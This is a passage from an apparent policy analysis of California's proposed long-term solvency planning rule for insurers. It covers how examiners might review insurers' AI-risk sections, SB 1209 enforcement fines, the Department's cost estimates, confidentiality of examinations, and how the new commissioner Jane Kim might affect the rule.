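Insurance Journal reports that the Department wants the information to help it identify vulnerabilities sooner. A five-year wait doesn't suit that aim, especially for AI. Examiners will also find it hard to compare a file read in 2028 with one read in 2031, since the two insurers may be describing very different technology.

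The commissioner could solve much of this without changing the rule, because the law allows an examination at any time. In early 2028, the Department could request the AI sections from its ten most exposed insurers and read them together. That would be the quickest way to find out whether several companies depend on the same model.

A late examination lets examiners compare the projection for 2030 with what happened, which is an advantage. But the insurer has to keep its file current, and neither the October draft nor the June notice tells it to save earlier versions. A company that overwrote its 2027 projection would destroy the best evidence of how well it forecasts. Insurers should keep a dated copy of each version.

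### Signs of a poor file

The October draft from the California Department of Insurance lists what the file must contain but sets no standard for the quality of the analysis. Examiners will have to judge that for themselves. In an AI section, these would be reasonable grounds for suspicion:

| Sign | How it might look | What an examiner could ask |
|---|---|---|
| Generic text | The file discusses AI without naming a system or supplier | Would any sentence become false if a competitor's name replaced the company's? |
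| No numbers | The insurer expects AI claims to rise by 2040 but gives no range | How many customers use the same model, and what would it cost if one in ten faced a claim? |
| Unexplained omissions | One sentence says that the company considered technology and found nothing material | What loss did the company estimate, and what threshold did it use? |
| No link to capital | The file gives a $25 million loss and stops there | What would the RBC ratio be afterward, and how would the company restore it? |
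| Old information | The list of AI systems dates from 2027 and the examination is in 2031 | Which systems has the company added, and which decisions do they now make? |

A very precise figure for AI claims in 2050 should also make examiners suspicious.

### What the Department can do about a weak file

Neither the October draft nor the June notice contains a penalty. Examiners could identify serious problems but couldn't make a company correct them immediately without a separate enforcement action, according to *California bill would give insurance department new enforcement powers* in the Santa Monica Daily Press.

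A separate law, SB 1209, changes this on 1 January 2027, a year before the files are due. It lets the state fine an insurer up to $20,000 per violation for failing to fix problems that examiners found, according to Alin's *California Insurance Law Holds Insurers Accountable for Exam Violations* (2026). Lara sponsored the bill and State Senator Ben Allen wrote it. The bill became law on 30 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1209* (2026).

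Under the June version of the bill, the insurer and the commissioner agree on a deadline for each correction, and the commissioner can extend it for good cause. If the insurer misses the deadline, the commissioner can order it to a hearing, possibly before one of the Department's administrative law judges. An insurer that loses must pay the penalty and carry out the report's recommendations, though it can appeal to a court.

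The law probably covers financial examinations, though this isn't obvious. The Assembly committee's background note discusses only market conduct examinations, which check whether insurers treat customers lawfully. But *Department of Insurance in Need of Stronger Oversight and Enforcement Authority*, from Senator Ben Allen's office, says the bill covers both kinds, and the June version of the bill applies to examination reports in general.

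A more serious limit is that some recommendations don't involve violations. The first version of the bill would have required insurers to follow every recommendation in a report, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 1209 (Allen)* (2026). By June, the bill covered only corrective action for violations.

For AI, this difference could determine whether examiners have any leverage. An insurer that calls an AI risk material but includes no projection for 2040 has broken the rule, so the Department could fine it for refusing to add one. If the examiner recommends a stress test that assumes an AI model fails, the insurer could reply that the rule requires stress tests only for climate. If the insurer decides that AI is not material, the examiner would have trouble calling that a violation, because the October draft leaves the decision to the insurer.

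The fines are also small. The June version counts failures by category of corrective action, so an insurer with no materiality assessment, projections or stress tests might face three penalties, or $60,000. For a company with $400 million in annual premium, that is 0.015 percent of premium. The order to do the work would matter more. Allen, who wrote a bill to force insurers to comply with examiners' reports, said that most already do so voluntarily.

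Insurers pay for their own examinations, which gives them another reason to write a clear file. The California Department of Insurance's *Schedule of Examination Fees for Fiscal Year 2025-26* (2026) sets the rate at $254 an hour for field examiners and $475 for actuaries. If an unclear AI section took an extra 40 hours of a field examiner's time and 20 of an actuary's, the insurer would owe another $19,660. That is almost as much as the maximum fine for one failure, and the Department could collect it without a hearing.

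### What it can do about a badly exposed insurer

An insurer can also submit an excellent file that contains alarming results. In the stress test described earlier, the insurer's RBC ratio fell from 400 to 180 percent. The Department's RBC powers depend on the insurer's actual ratio, so a hypothetical 180 percent doesn't trigger them.

An examiner could recommend more reinsurance or lower policy limits, but the rule doesn't let the Department order the insurer to raise the $15 million it was short. Still, the file may strengthen the insurer's existing duty to "seek" capital above the RBC minimum. A company that calculated a $15 million shortfall in 2027 and had done nothing about it by 2031 would struggle to show that it had sought that capital. It is unclear whether the Department could punish such inaction as a violation.

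Section 1011 of the Insurance Code lets the commissioner ask a court for control of an insurer if an examination finds that its continued operation would be hazardous to policyholders, creditors or the public. A company with four times its benchmark capital is very unlikely to meet that test because of a hypothetical loss.

| Power | Where it comes from | When it could apply to AI |
|---|---|---|
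| Require a written long-term analysis | The new rule | When a domestic insurer has more than $50 million of premium and considers an AI risk material |
| Demand records and question staff under oath | Earlier examination law | In any examination |
| Recommend changes | Earlier examination law | In any examination |
| Fine the insurer up to $20,000 per failure | SB 1209, from 2027 | When the insurer doesn't correct a violation, such as a missing projection |
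| Require a capital plan or take control | Earlier RBC law | When the insurer's actual RBC ratio is too low |
| Ask a court for control | Earlier insolvency law | When the insurer's present condition is hazardous |

### The official cost estimates

The Department expects the new reviews to take 846 staff hours a year, or about 30 hours per examination, and to cost $81,000 annually. The total is less than half of one full-time employee's year, and the Department doesn't expect its budget to change.

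The 30 hours are an average. Examinations of small insurers should take less time, because these insurers only have to keep a portfolio of their customers' risk-reducing technology. If they account for half of the 28 examinations each year and take 8 hours each, examiners would have about 52 hours for each larger insurer. In that time, they would have to check climate stress tests at three dates, investment targets, plans for new products and the analysis of every other material risk. They could confirm that there is an AI section and ask a few good questions about it, but they could hardly redo its calculations.

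The Department's estimate of $1,422 per insurer looks less plausible. At the Department's own rates, that would buy less than six hours of a field examiner's time, or three hours of an actuary's. Those rates include overheads, so a fairer comparison uses the $96 an hour implied by the Department's $81,000 estimate, which gives about 15 hours. The Department seems to expect its examiners to spend twice as long reading the average file as the insurer spends writing it.

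Examination fees widen the gap. If the Department bills its 30 extra hours at $254 an hour, the average examination will cost an insurer about $7,700 more. Even spread over five years, that is more than $1,500 a year, which exceeds the whole estimate without counting the cost of preparing the analysis.

The June notice doesn't give the hours the Department assumed for each insurer. The Department's estimate of $151,000 in direct costs could be reasonable if most of the 106 companies are below the $50 million threshold and the rest have already done nearly all the work for other regulators. However, many insurers above the threshold are too small to need an ORSA. The Department also predicts a loss of $281,000 in economic output and 0.92 jobs. These figures presumably follow from the direct cost estimate, so if that estimate is wrong, they would be wrong to the same degree.

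As a rough alternative, suppose 40 insurers each spend 200 hours on the full analysis and the other 66 each spend 10 hours on a portfolio, all at $100 an hour. The total would be $866,000, nearly six times the official figure, or about $8,200 per insurer on average. The hours are guesses, and insurers do not appear to have published their own estimate. At $20,000, the full analysis would cost an insurer with $50 million in premium 0.04 percent of that premium. The official estimate is probably much too low, but the cost would have to be many times higher than this rough estimate to be a strong argument against the rule.

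The low estimate is a bigger problem for the quality of the files. If the Department believes a day or two is enough, its examiners may accept files written in that time.

### Confidentiality and what the public loses

Insurers will show their analysis to examiners in confidence. The Insurance Code already keeps risk-based capital (RBC) reports and plans confidential, except for anything that must appear in public accounts. The long-term file is neither an RBC report nor an RBC plan, so its confidentiality seems to come mainly from the examination process.

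Insurers have good reasons to want the analysis kept confidential, particularly for AI. A candid analysis might show criminals which claims system has the weakest controls. Policyholders' lawyers would want the company's own estimate of how often its software wrongly rejects claims. Investors might mistake a severe scenario for a forecast and sell their shares.

The public can still read some of the results, because the California Department of Insurance posts examination reports online. A report might show, for example, that an insurer had no long-term plan. But examiners can also put findings in a private letter to management, and a weakness in an AI system would often belong there.

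Because examinations are confidential, a business cannot find out whether its liability insurer could survive the failure of an AI model that thousands of companies use. Researchers cannot test whether insurers that plan further ahead fail less often, and nobody outside the Department can tell whether examiners challenge weak files. Public Citizen and its co-signers warn that insurers' transition plans can become a tool for greenwashing unless the Department validates what the insurers claim. Confidentiality prevents anyone outside the Department from doing that validation in its place.

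Ceres, a nonprofit that works with investors and companies on climate risk, supports the rule. *Ceres supports California proposal on long-term insurance solvency planning* (Mixides, 2026) quotes its chief program officer, Steven Rothstein, as saying the rule would provide "much needed visibility into how carriers are preparing for future risk". But that visibility would be for examiners. When the California Department of Insurance announced the June proposal, it quoted Rothstein praising it for ensuring that "key stakeholders have the information they need", which overstates what policyholders will get.

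Ceres's research helps explain why it wants more than public disclosure. In May 2026 it found that over 83 percent of the insurance groups it assessed reported on all four parts of the usual climate framework, but fewer than 11 percent of the data points were detailed enough to inform decisions. Reporting on plans and targets had weakened since 2021. Confidentiality may encourage insurers to be more candid, but they could still cover all of California's headings with little useful detail if examiners let them.

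In its June announcement, the Department compared its confidential oversight of insurers to the Federal Reserve's oversight of banks. The comparison is awkward because the Federal Reserve publishes each large bank's results from its yearly stress tests. California could take the more modest step of publishing combined results, including how many insurers considered AI material, what thresholds they used and the range of losses they projected, without naming any insurer. With so few insurers, it would have to group the figures carefully, and collecting a full set would take about four years at the current pace.

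### A new commissioner

Jane Kim will take over from Lara in January 2027, the month SB 1209 takes effect. Kim defeated Allen, the law's author, in the November election. If the Department keeps to 28 examinations a year, it will read 84 of the 106 files before Kim's first term ends.

Kim plans to review Lara's insurance reforms but does not appear to have said whether the solvency rule is among them. Kim's platform, as Jergler describes it, includes natural disaster insurance for everyone, safer homes, more transparency from insurers and ensuring that premiums go to paying claims. The transparency goal is the closest to this rule, and publishing combined results would be consistent with that goal. Carroll (2026), in *Insurers hope to work with Kim on CA insurance ‘crisis’*, reports that the industry still hopes for a team approach.

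Repealing or rewriting the rule would take another rulemaking, but Kim could change its effect much faster through the examinations. The commissioner decides which insurers to examine early, how hard examiners press on AI and whether to seek fines. A commissioner with little interest in risks as distant as 2050 could leave the rule unchanged and let the analyses go unreviewed.

Kim's main proposal, a public wildfire plan, could also affect the rule indirectly. The plan would put the wildfire portion of home insurance premiums into a state-managed fund of $3 billion to $6 billion, according to Ding (2026), in *New California Insurance Commissioner’s Bold Plan For State-Run Wildfire Insurance*. It needs the support of lawmakers and the governor. If it passed, insurers would have to redo their wildfire projections, and some might no longer have to submit any projections to the Department. For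 example, a home insurer with $55 million of premium that paid $8 million into the fund could fall below the $50 million threshold, depending on how the law counted the money.
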